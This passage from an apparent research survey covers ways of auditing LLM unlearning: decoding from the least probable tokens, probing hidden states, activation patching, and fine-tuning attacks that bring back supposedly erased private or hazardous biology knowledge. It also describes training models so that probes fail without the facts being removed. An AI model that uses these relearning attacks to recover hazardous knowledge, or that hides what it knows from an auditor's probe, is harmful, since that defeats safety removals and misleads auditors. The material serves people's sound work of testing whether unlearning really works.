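To check whether the format alone had produced the answers, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned another DeepSeek-7B on the same data without the forgotten items and treated it as the gold standard. Taking the least probable characters left this model's scores for postcodes and insurance numbers unchanged and changed its scores for blood types and birth years only slightly. The postcode test had just 20 questions about five people, but random guessing would get only about 7% of the characters right.

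The other methods gave mixed results. These scores come from a part of the study that also tested rounding the models' weights. For insurance numbers, the score reflects the share of digits that would need correcting. For birth years, it is the average distance from the true year, with 20 years or more counting as 100%. A lower score after the change in decoding means more of the information came back.

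| Method | Birth years, normal → least probable | Insurance numbers, normal → least probable |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% → 32% | 87% → 36% |
| Gradient difference | 69% → 44% | 93% → 16% |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 85% → 7% | 100% → 11% |
| Negative preference optimization | 50% → 96% | 87% → 84% |

Negative preference optimization resisted this attack. Hu and colleagues interpret its low starting score on birth years as a sign that it had not fully erased them. But guessing at random between 1975 and 2005 would score about 49%, so 50% is close to what a model that didn't know the birth years would score. A score of 100% means that the model never came within 20 years of the correct year. Choosing the most probable allowed digits recovered little more.

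For postcodes, the researchers also collected the model's N most probable candidates. They found that when N was 10 or more, the best candidate was closer to the true postcode than the best of N random postcodes, which suggests that some information remained. A comparison with the gold-standard model would have been more convincing.

The fifth method trained the model to reply with phrases such as "I don't know". This hides the answer without lowering its rank, so the researchers took the most probable allowed characters instead of the model's reply. In DeepSeek-7B, the forgetting score fell from 82% to 3% for birth years, from 85% to 10% for blood types, from 47% to 13% for postcodes and from 53% to 33% for insurance numbers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, and its postcode score fell from 100% to 30%. The refusals had hidden answers that were still in the model, just as a black box drawn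 over text in a document leaves the text in the file.

The tester needs to know the format of the secret and which unlearning method the developer used, because the method determines whether to look at the top or the bottom of the list. A service that returns only its few most probable tokens would block the attack on gradient ascent, but anyone with the model's weights can calculate every probability. Some unlearning settings made the secret harder to recover, but they often made the model's other answers substantially worse.

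Hu and colleagues consider their results an underestimate because they used only the output probabilities. Even if those probabilities matched the gold standard exactly, the model might still store the postcodes in its internal states, or output them after further training.

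## Testing what the model holds inside

A fact can remain in a model's hidden states without appearing in its answers, much as a PDF's font map can still contain the characters of a deleted password. Anyone who has the model's weights can run it and record these states. The usual tool for searching them is a probe, a small model trained to extract one kind of information from another model's internal states.

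### How a probe works

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models where 108 invented people were born, then made the models unlearn the birthplaces of 48 of them. Each birthplace was one of 12 cities. To test whether an unlearned model still held the forgotten ones, Kaleem:

1. gave the model unfinished sentences about each of the 48 people, such as "[name] was born in the city of";
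2. recorded the hidden state at the last word, at several layers;
3. trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the city from the states of 36 of the people;
4. used it to predict the cities of the other 12, and rotated the groups until the test had covered everyone.

The probe's training data excludes the birthplaces of the 12 people in the test, so the probe cannot have memorised them. It can still succeed if the model represents "Paris" similarly for everyone born there. Guessing would be right one time in 12, or about 8%.

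### When a good score means little

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model's states contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's states cannot contain labels made up afterwards, so any success comes from the probe memorising them.

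*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that gets 70% of forgotten answers right and 60% of random labels right has a selectivity of only 10 points. On one grammatical task, Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy, which is a reason to limit a probe's capacity.

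A probe can also score well by using a shortcut instead of the information it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes models partway through a chain of reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position. In an unlearning test, the shortcut might be the type of question. A probe that detects a question about a year can output a common year, so the tester should shuffle the answers only among questions of the same type.

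The most important control is a reference model, as it is when testing a model's answers. In Kaleem's test, probes on the reference model were right about 10% of the time, close to chance.

### Facts that the final layers ignore

A model's last step multiplies the hidden state by a grid of weights to give every token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If two cities score 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the probability they share, and it still gets 88% if both scores rise by 5. A fact could therefore move the hidden state in a direction that raises every score equally, without changing the answer.

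Reisizadeh and colleagues express this as two bounds in their theorem:

information in the answer ≤ ε² × V

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

Here ε measures how unevenly the scores respond to movement in that direction. V and N are two measures of how far the fact spreads the states along that direction, and τ² is the variance of the noise along it. Because ε appears only in the first line, training can push ε to zero without reducing the information the state contains about the fact. The proof assumes that the rest of the state contains no information about the fact, and it shows only that a model could hide a fact this way.

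To test what unlearned models still hold inside, the researchers built a probe that writes out answers. They copied the model's last step, attached the copy to an earlier layer, and trained it on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers. Then they had it answer the other 20% of the questions. They tested gradient difference, negative preference optimization, RMU and several newer variants on TOFU, the news part of MUSE, and the biology part of WMDP, though not every method on every benchmark.

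One MUSE question is about the year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Llama 2 7B answered 2004 after unlearning with negative preference optimization, 2000 after unlearning with a variant called SimNPO, and 2001 with another variant, SAM. A probe on a layer near the end of the model gave the correct year, 2005, in all three cases.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked models to continue news articles word for word. Negative preference optimization lowered the score from 56.3 to 0.3, and SAM lowered it to zero, but probes at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the wording. On factual questions, the unlearned models' answers alone showed that they had kept some of the information. The answers scored between 39 and 53, compared with 64 before unlearning, and probes on the last layers scored higher than the answers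 did.

RMU did best on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, reducing accuracy to 31%, compared with about 42% for SimNPO and negative preference optimization. But it leaked substantially more knowledge than the other two when the probe could write free answers. Earlier researchers, using linear probes that only chose among the options, had found little knowledge in RMU models.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly makes the last stage of the model insensitive to information that is still there. Their probe results are weaker evidence than they could be, because the researchers did not report results for the same probe on a reference model or with shuffled labels. For Llama 2 7B, the copied last step has about 131 million weights, which gives the probe a lot of capacity. They also describe splitting TOFU by question. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe could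 learn an author's genre from one question and use it on another.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for forgotten facts inside a model without training a probe on those facts. They estimated how the model's later layers would transform an intermediate state, then checked whether the forgotten author's name appeared among the top ten resulting tokens. They counted only questions where the model's actual answer did not contain the name. They scaled the results so that 0 is the level of a reference model and 1 is the level before unlearning.

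Of 398 publicly available models that had unlearned part of TOFU, 85% kept more access to the names than the reference model did, and the median score was 0.69. The median varied widely by method: it was 1.00 for a method that trains the model to say "I don't know" and 0.00 for negative preference optimization. These results support the general finding of hidden leakage, but they don't show that every method leaves it.

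### Training a model to pass the test

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a repair called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains probes at four layers to extract as much as they can, and trains the model to make the best of those probes fail:

total loss = forget loss + α × (retain loss) − β × (average loss of the probes).

The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. Training took about two hours longer than ordinary negative preference optimization.

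In the stag-party example, a PARS model answered 2012, and its probe produced "2 Silicon Valley techies". The probe was on one of the four layers PARS had trained against, where the method could most easily succeed. After brief fine-tuning on part of MUSE's forget set, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reciting articles and 45.3 for facts, compared with 41.3 and 50.1 for SAM. The paper's text incorrectly gives these improvements as 61% and 19%; they are 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS did no better after fine-tuning than plain negative preference optimization. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each TOFU question, the PARS model's leakage score was still 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning.

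Song and colleagues tried something similar with their own measure, penalising access during unlearning. As they increased the penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. Training had made the facts harder for that particular test to detect without removing them. PARS may be harder to evade because it keeps retraining its probes as the model changes. Even so, if a developer trained a model against a probe, a low score on that probe is poor evidence of removal, and an auditor should use a different test.

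### Residual knowledge in bits

The audit by Goel and colleagues measures information about whether a text belonged to the forget set. They call the information found in the states of both the original and unlearned models *residual knowledge*, and the information found only in the original model's states *unlearned knowledge*.

To estimate residual knowledge, they train two logistic-regression probes, one on the final-layer states of each model. Both predict whether a text was in the forget set, and the training penalises them for disagreeing. Then

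residual knowledge = H(Y) − ½(loss₁ + loss₂),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about membership before looking at any states. If half the texts belong to the forget set, H(Y) is 1 bit, and an average loss of 0.6 bits leaves 0.4 bits of residual knowledge. Better probes might find more, so the researchers treat the figure as a lower bound.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU:

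| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | not reported | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model's near-zero score is a useful check on the measurement. The other figures are rough. The unlearned and residual parts should, by definition, add up to the information in the original model. That total should be the same for every unlearning method, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89. The ranking is more trustworthy because it was the same in models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

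The researchers then compared residual knowledge with the success of two known attacks. One fine-tunes the model on a small set of harmless texts. The other edits the model's activations as it runs, removing a direction associated with refusing to answer. Across the three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of the first attack and 0.45 to 0.56 with the second. A standard test for whether a text was in the training data had lower correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44. Residual knowledge is therefore a useful warning sign, but even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in attack success unexplained.

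Goel and colleagues also use the two probes to decide when a model should decline a question. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author in TOFU, probe confidence that the text was in the forget set fell from 95% on the original model to 17% on the unlearned one. For a question about Xin Lee Williams, another invented author in TOFU, it fell only from 92% to 85%, so the system would decline to answer. A company using this method would have to keep running the original model, which still contains everything the unlearned model was supposed to forget.

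### Moving states between models

A probe can show that information is readable from a model's internal states, but not whether the model could use it. Activation patching tests this by copying internal states from one model into another while the second model runs, then checking how its output changes.

In 2024, Hong, Zou and colleagues used this technique in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* to find out which parts of a model unlearning changes. Each layer has a component that works a little like a lookup table. It stores vectors, which researchers believe hold much of a model's factual knowledge, and calculates a coefficient for each vector that determines how much it contributes. A separate component, attention, moves information between words.

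The researchers made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using gradient difference and a method based on preferences between answers. They then put parts of the original model back, a few layers at a time. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's predictions matched the original's again, and 0 means no improvement.

Restoring the stored vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring just the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning had left the stored knowledge unchanged but altered how the model retrieved it.

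The first result is strong evidence that changes to the stored vectors did not cause the forgetting. The other results are harder to interpret, because the restored coefficients came from the original model while it was answering the same question and could have contained part of the answer.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy internal states from the unlearned model into the original. If the original can still produce the answer from those states, they probably contain the fact. But the original might also retrieve the fact in its own later layers, so the researchers first copy in states from a reference model to measure how much the answer worsens when the states lack the fact.

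In one example, the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, states from the reference model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30, and states from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.30. Unlearning had therefore removed about 23% of the knowledge that the reference model lacked at that layer. The average score across the relevant layers, with more weight on those that encoded more of the fact, was 0.21. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is erased to the level of the reference model.

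A simpler test, the logit lens, applies the model's last step directly to an intermediate state. It scored the same example 0.80, which suggests that most of the fact was gone. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the states, so a fixed method of reading them no longer detects the fact, even though the original model's remaining layers can still decode it.

The patching score also worked as expected on models whose training history the researchers knew. Small Llama models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. But an average score can hide large differences between question types. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

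### A probe that finds nothing

RMU had the lowest residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues, and linear probes on RMU models generally score low. But Deeb and Roger point out that jailbreaks still extract the information from these models. A probe can miss knowledge that is still in the weights, because it reads only the activations that a particular question produces, and RMU scrambles those.

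To test probes on models that were certain to contain the facts, Kaleem froze the lower layers and ran unlearning only on the upper ones. The states in the lower layers therefore stayed identical to those of a model that still contained every birthplace. These models' answers were almost indistinguishable from a reference model's, but probes could tell the models apart. When Kaleem compared a randomly chosen forgotten person from each model, the frozen-layer model had the higher probe score 81% to 91% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

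The probes passed that test but then failed to detect that some models had not fully forgotten. On Qwen3-0.6B, they identified the right city 10% of the time after RMU and 11% to 17% after negative preference optimization, compared with 10% for the reference model. Kaleem then fine-tuned the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half. By the same pairwise comparison, the RMU model improved more than the reference model 82% of the time.

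For negative preference optimization on that model, the figure was only 58% to 61%. This is weaker evidence, especially because Kaleem fine-tuned only one reference model and so could not measure how much reference models differ. Negative preference optimization also lowered the correct city's probability in the middle layers, which does not fit the idea that unlearning affects only the last stage.

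Output probabilities revealed that every unlearned model in the study had been altered. A model never trained on facts about a person should not give their true birthplace an especially low probability. Yet on Qwen3-0.6B, the correct city was about 2,400 times less probable after RMU than in the reference model, and at least 10 billion times less probable after negative preference optimization. Some of this was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people the models had never learned about, but they fell further for the people targeted for unlearning. This shows that unlearning had not restored the model to its earlier state, but it doesn't prove that the model still held each birthplace, because training might have made every city less likely for those people.

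A score for the whole model may also be a poor guide to any one fact. Song and colleagues found that models with more internal access recovered faster under fine-tuning, but their measure was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return (0.504, where 0.5 is chance). Dorian, who wants a model to forget one false accusation, could not rely on the model's overall score.

### Networks small enough to read

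In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of locating a fact in a large model by studying two-layer networks.

Each network received a row of on-off inputs and had to answer "yes" if every input in at least one group, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15, was on. After training, some neurons had clearly positive weights on the inputs in a particular group, so the researchers could see where the network had encoded it. They treated each group as a concept and made the network forget one, until it no longer recognised that group but still recognised the others.

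They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the group to be forgotten, then changes the original network's weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on everything except that group.

The researchers used cosine distance to measure how far each method had moved the relevant weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps on only the other groups, and counted the network as recovered if it recognised at least 80% of the forgotten group's examples.

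| Method | Distance from original weights | Networks that recovered | Median steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% | 37 |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% | 14 |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 0% | – |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the encoding of the forgotten group almost unchanged. They made a tiny adjustment that stopped the network from recognising the group, and training on other groups often undid that adjustment. After task-vector unlearning, fine-tuning moved the weights almost entirely along the line between the unlearned weights and the original ones. The average share of movement along that line was 0.99 or more for the forgotten group, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.4 expected from movement in a random direction for groups of four to eight inputs.

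The recovery criterion counted only correct "yes" answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer "yes" to everything could also have met it. The weights are better evidence because they show that the encoding existed before fine-tuning began.

The distilled networks had built a different encoding. They did not regain recognition of the forgotten group within 60 steps, even when the researchers fine-tuned them on all the original data, including that group. Training on that group alone brought recognition back in a median of 17 steps, but those examples were enough to teach it from scratch.

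## Testing whether fine-tuning brings the information back

An unlearned model can pass several tests of forgetting and still recover the lost answers after a little more training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the Yi-6B model scored 78.9% on a set of material before gradient ascent made it forget that material. Rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak, showing the model five examples from the forget set and rounding its weights all left accuracy below 0.1%. Further training raised it to 78.2%.

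But models also learn facts through training, so the model may have kept the answers all along, or the tester may have taught them again.

### Held-out facts

The fine-tuning test that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024 deals with this problem by keeping some of the forgotten facts away from the model:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another.
2. Make the model forget all of them.
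3. Fine-tune it on most of them.
4. Question it about the rest, the held-out facts.

Suppose a model seems to have forgotten the birth years of 100 unrelated people. A tester fine-tunes it on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. Those 20 birth years can't be inferred from the 80, so if the model now does much better than guessing, the information must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning.

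Training on some facts can bring back others because unlearning often seems to train a model to avoid a certain kind of answer in general. Training that undoes this for 80 of 100 people tends to undo it for the other 20 as well.

This works only if the facts are independent. Two questions about the same disease outbreak would not qualify, because learning the answer to one might help the model answer the other.

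### The 88% result

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Dataset | What the questions cover | Where the model learned the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years | When major events of the 20th century happened | Pretraining |
| MMLU | A general exam, with its subjects grouped so that they overlap little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous knowledge, without questions that overlap or test skills | Pretraining |
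| Random Birthdays | The birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning |

The researchers divided each forget set into five splits of 157 questions, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They did this twice with different held-out splits and averaged the results. For the unlearning, they rewrote the facts as plain sentences so that a method had to remove the facts and not just a question format.

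The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The researchers set the strength of each so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. At these strengths, gradient difference and RMU considerably lowered accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers lowered it less.

After fine-tuning, the model regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the held-out questions, on all three pretraining datasets and with all three methods. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the Years questions, the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%, and fine-tuning still brought the forgotten answers back. The need to preserve the model's other abilities therefore does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

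The invented birthdays gave a different result. Most of them came back after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. Borisiuk and colleagues likewise found facts from pretraining harder to unlearn, so tests that add their facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, can make a method look more effective than it is.

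### The recovery rate never reaches zero

The 88% is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning),

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score.

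A model that has lost all of the information still gets some answers right by chance. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model scores 70%, the recovery rate is 25 ÷ 70, or about 36%. If the original scores 90%, the recovery rate from guessing is 28%. The recovery rate of less than 35% for the birthdays may therefore mean that almost none of the information came back.

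Subtracting the score of a reference model puts guessing at zero:

corrected rate = (unlearned − reference) ÷ (original − reference).

If the original score is 70% and the reference score is 25%, correcting for the reference score lowers a recovery rate of 88% to 81%, which hardly changes the main finding. The same correction lowers a rate of 50%, which could be read as half the knowledge surviving, to 22%.

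A low rate can also mean that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger checked for this with a model that was certain to contain the facts. They froze the upper half of its layers and trained it on invented birthdays until it got 98% of the birthdays right. They then froze the lower half instead and used gradient difference to train it to forget some people's birthdays but keep other people's, so that it could not just avoid all questions about birthdays. Accuracy was then 35% on the birthdays it was trained to forget and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

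The researchers acknowledge that a method could still pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model instead of removing it, because restoring some facts would then not bring back the others.

### Training on unrelated material

Fine-tuning can bring information back even when the training data contains none of the forgotten facts. In one small experiment, someone fine-tuned six versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned with a different method, on school mathematics problems. Scores on WMDP's biology questions rose for all six. The RMU model went from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the 73.2% of the model before unlearning, while its MMLU score fell slightly. The gradient difference model's MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%. Training had repaired that model's general ability, so its higher biology score is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge in particular came back. The rise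 is less ambiguous for the other five methods.

Even there, a higher score can overstate what came back. The same experimenter had also restored answers by editing the models' activations, and read the reasoning two of the models wrote on questions where their answer had changed from wrong to right. The reasoning supported the right answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of it. In the rest, it contradicted the chosen answer, didn't support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern. But even on questions these models had got right all along, the reasoning was sound only 60% to 63% of the time, so damage from the unlearning caused some of the confusion.

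*Erase or Hide?* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and found that the target knowledge returned in most of them. Training on a tenth of the forget set had a larger effect. In the worst case, accuracy on the other nine tenths rose from zero to more than 60%.

It seems odd that mathematics problems would restore biology. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, trace such returns to shared sentence structure. They made Llama 2 7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to bring back the answers to questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's name. They compared two sets of training data:

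- **Same people, different sentences.** These were other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same sentences, different people.** These asked for the full names of authors whom the model was supposed to remember.

The second set consistently brought back more names, even though the first set contained them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while a few updates on the second set restored forgotten names. The second set never mentions "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", and a model is very unlikely to invent that name by chance, so it must have come from the weights.

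The researchers explain this by looking at which words the unlearning had suppressed. Many of the answers begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent made this shared phrase much less probable but had a smaller effect on the names. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then completed it with the right name.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, concluded that a shared topic matters most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so the models trained for longer on some than on others. When every model was trained for the same number of steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry. But that comparison counted words shared with the original model's answers, and this score can rise when a model regains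 fluency without regaining the facts.

To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in many ways before the unlearning. Gradient ascent then had no single phrase to suppress, so it had to act on the names, and after 50 steps the same attack no longer recovered them. Paraphrasing also made the unlearning faster and less damaging to the rest of the model.

A tester who picks training data by topic alone could therefore miss knowledge that similarly worded data would bring back. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has the same problem, because a filter for dangerous topics would not block text on a harmless topic whose sentence structure brings the knowledge back.

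Fine-tuning on unrelated text does not always bring the information back. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned an RMU version of another model, Zephyr-7B, on up to 500 passages from Wikipedia. Its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions stayed at about 31%. The model, the text and probably the amount of training differed from the mathematics experiment, so both results can be right. But a tester who had tried only the Wikipedia passages might have concluded that RMU resists fine-tuning.

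### Could the test be teaching the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests may add the knowledge they are meant to detect. To show this, they used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have been trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these invented authors significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions.

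They attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For example, if the right options tended to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones, a model could learn to spot them without knowing anything about the authors. A simpler explanation may also be that the set has ten questions about each author, so if the researchers split it by question, the model could have learned in training about some of the people it was tested on.

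Either way, the objection is serious, because a model that had lost the facts would also have improved. A tester who only compared its scores before and after fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that it still had them. Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this error if they resemble the training questions in a way that helps the model answer them.

The result can also depend on how the tester scores the answers. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on biology questions and scored them by which letter (A, B, C or D) each model favored, accuracy returned to about the original level. When they scored the models by which option's full text had the highest probability, accuracy often did not recover, especially after negative preference optimization. They recommend reporting results in several formats and stating how much information a tester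 may put into the model.

They estimate that amount for an attack that searches for a 100-token prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt can hold about 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). The attack got 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions right, and storing that many answers takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55), so the prompt had room for them. That doesn't show that the prompt contained them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so any other answers in the prompt could only have come from the models it ran on. One of these was the original model, so some knowledge could have leaked from there.

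A fine-tuning test depends on how much the added information reveals about the held-out answers. The answers to 628 four-option questions carry up to 1,256 bits, but if the questions are independent, none of those bits reveals anything about the answers to the 157 held-out questions.

A second reply to the objection, besides independence, is to give the same training to a model that never knew the facts. When Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birthdays, the best score was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Picking the best of several runs may account for some of the difference. They had no such control for the pretraining datasets, which produced the 88% figure, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained on everything except those facts. Still, to explain that figure, re-teaching would have had to raise a model's score from near chance to almost its original level,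 a far larger effect than the birthday control showed.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, provide a more direct comparison. They gave a reference model and several unlearned models the same fine-tuning on TOFU and measured extraction strength, a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answers a model can reproduce. These are the results for a Llama model with a billion parameters:

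| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on retained authors | After training on retained and forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Training on the retained authors taught the reference model nothing about the forgotten ones. Its score barely moved even when the training data included forgotten authors, so the training was too brief to teach much. The unlearned models must therefore have already contained most of what they regained.

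A recovered ability to write sentences can't fully explain the higher score either. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model in general, so some of the gain could come from repairing that damage. But a repaired model without the facts should have scored about the same as the reference model, and this one scored far higher.

The size of the gap varies. In a three-billion-parameter version of the model, the increase after training on retained authors was only 0.026 for negative preference optimization, compared with 0.007 for the reference model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) calls for the same kind of comparison of hidden states, to check whether unlearning changes them in the way that retraining would.

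The objection therefore defeats tests that only compare a model before and after training. It is much weaker against tests with independent facts and a reference model, and it hardly applies when the answer is an invented full name that no one could guess.

The amount of training matters too. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples raised its score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, and learning the format alone seems unlikely to have doubled the score.

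### Methods built to resist fine-tuning

Some unlearning methods are designed to make relearning difficult. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger obtained a RepNoise model from its developers and fine-tuned it with many learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings, its accuracy on held-out facts was as high as that of the original model after fine-tuning.

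They did not test another method, Tampering Attack Resistance, because its developers had already shown that it fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also found that LoRA, a common form of this fine-tuning, brought back forgotten names faster than training all the weights did, so a tester should try both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

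Tian and Zhou's method, ALMPU, first looks for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) that matter most for the hazardous material. It then alternates between training the model with RMU and learning small disturbances to those heads that push the model back towards its original answers, so that the next round of RMU has to work despite them. The researchers expect the resulting model to withstand similar disturbances from fine-tuning.

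They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on up to 50 texts from the forget set after each kind of unlearning. They report the results as 100% minus accuracy. Converted back to accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 64.6%, they are:

| Method | No fine-tuning | 5 texts | 10 texts | 20 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
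| Negative preference optimization | 30.0% | 47.5% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 29.1% | 40.8% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| ALMPU | 29.9% | 29.1% | 33.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

ALMPU clearly delayed the return of the information, but after fine-tuning on 50 texts the model had regained 80% of the accuracy it had lost. On the unrelated Wikipedia passages, ALMPU did no better than ordinary RMU.

This test had no reference model, so fine-tuning could have re-taught some of the information that came back, which would make ALMPU look worse than it is. But the attack was small, using 50 texts where Deeb and Roger trained on 628 questions, and nothing in the table suggests that ALMPU's accuracy had stopped rising.

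The five-text result for RMU is also far below the 62.4% that Łucki and colleagues got from five examples with the same base model and unlearning method. Tian and Zhou attribute the difference to format, since they trained on the original documents and the earlier researchers used multiple-choice questions. They consider their version fairer because it matches the format of the unlearning data. But an attacker will use whatever works, so an audit of a weights claim should test several formats and report the strongest result.

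*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested older methods and its own, K-FADE, against 200 steps of fine-tuning, and none of them withstood it. K-FADE held up best when the training text came from Wikipedia but failed on documents about related biology. A company can store K-FADE's change to the weights and add it again after a customer has fine-tuned the model. This lowered the hazardous-knowledge score even when the customer had trained on part of the forget set. The defence is practical only for a company that keeps its weights private, because someone who has downloaded them will not add the change back.

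### The best current results

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily. Training could make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in many ways, including removing that fact or damaging the model's general concept of a capital. When the researchers trained a model to forget "The capital of France is Paris", the update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the target sentence.

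Fine-tuning easily repairs damage to such general concepts, because almost any related text uses them, and the forgotten fact returns along with the concept. In 50 unlearning runs, the researchers recorded how far accuracy had fallen by the time the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Later fine-tuning undid only the forgetting that came after this point. Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5% drop in accuracy on retained data, which may be why almost all the forgotten information came back in their experiment.

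CIR is designed to change only what is specific to the unwanted fact. It finds the directions in the model's activations and gradients that many texts share, removes them, and calculates the weight update from what is left.

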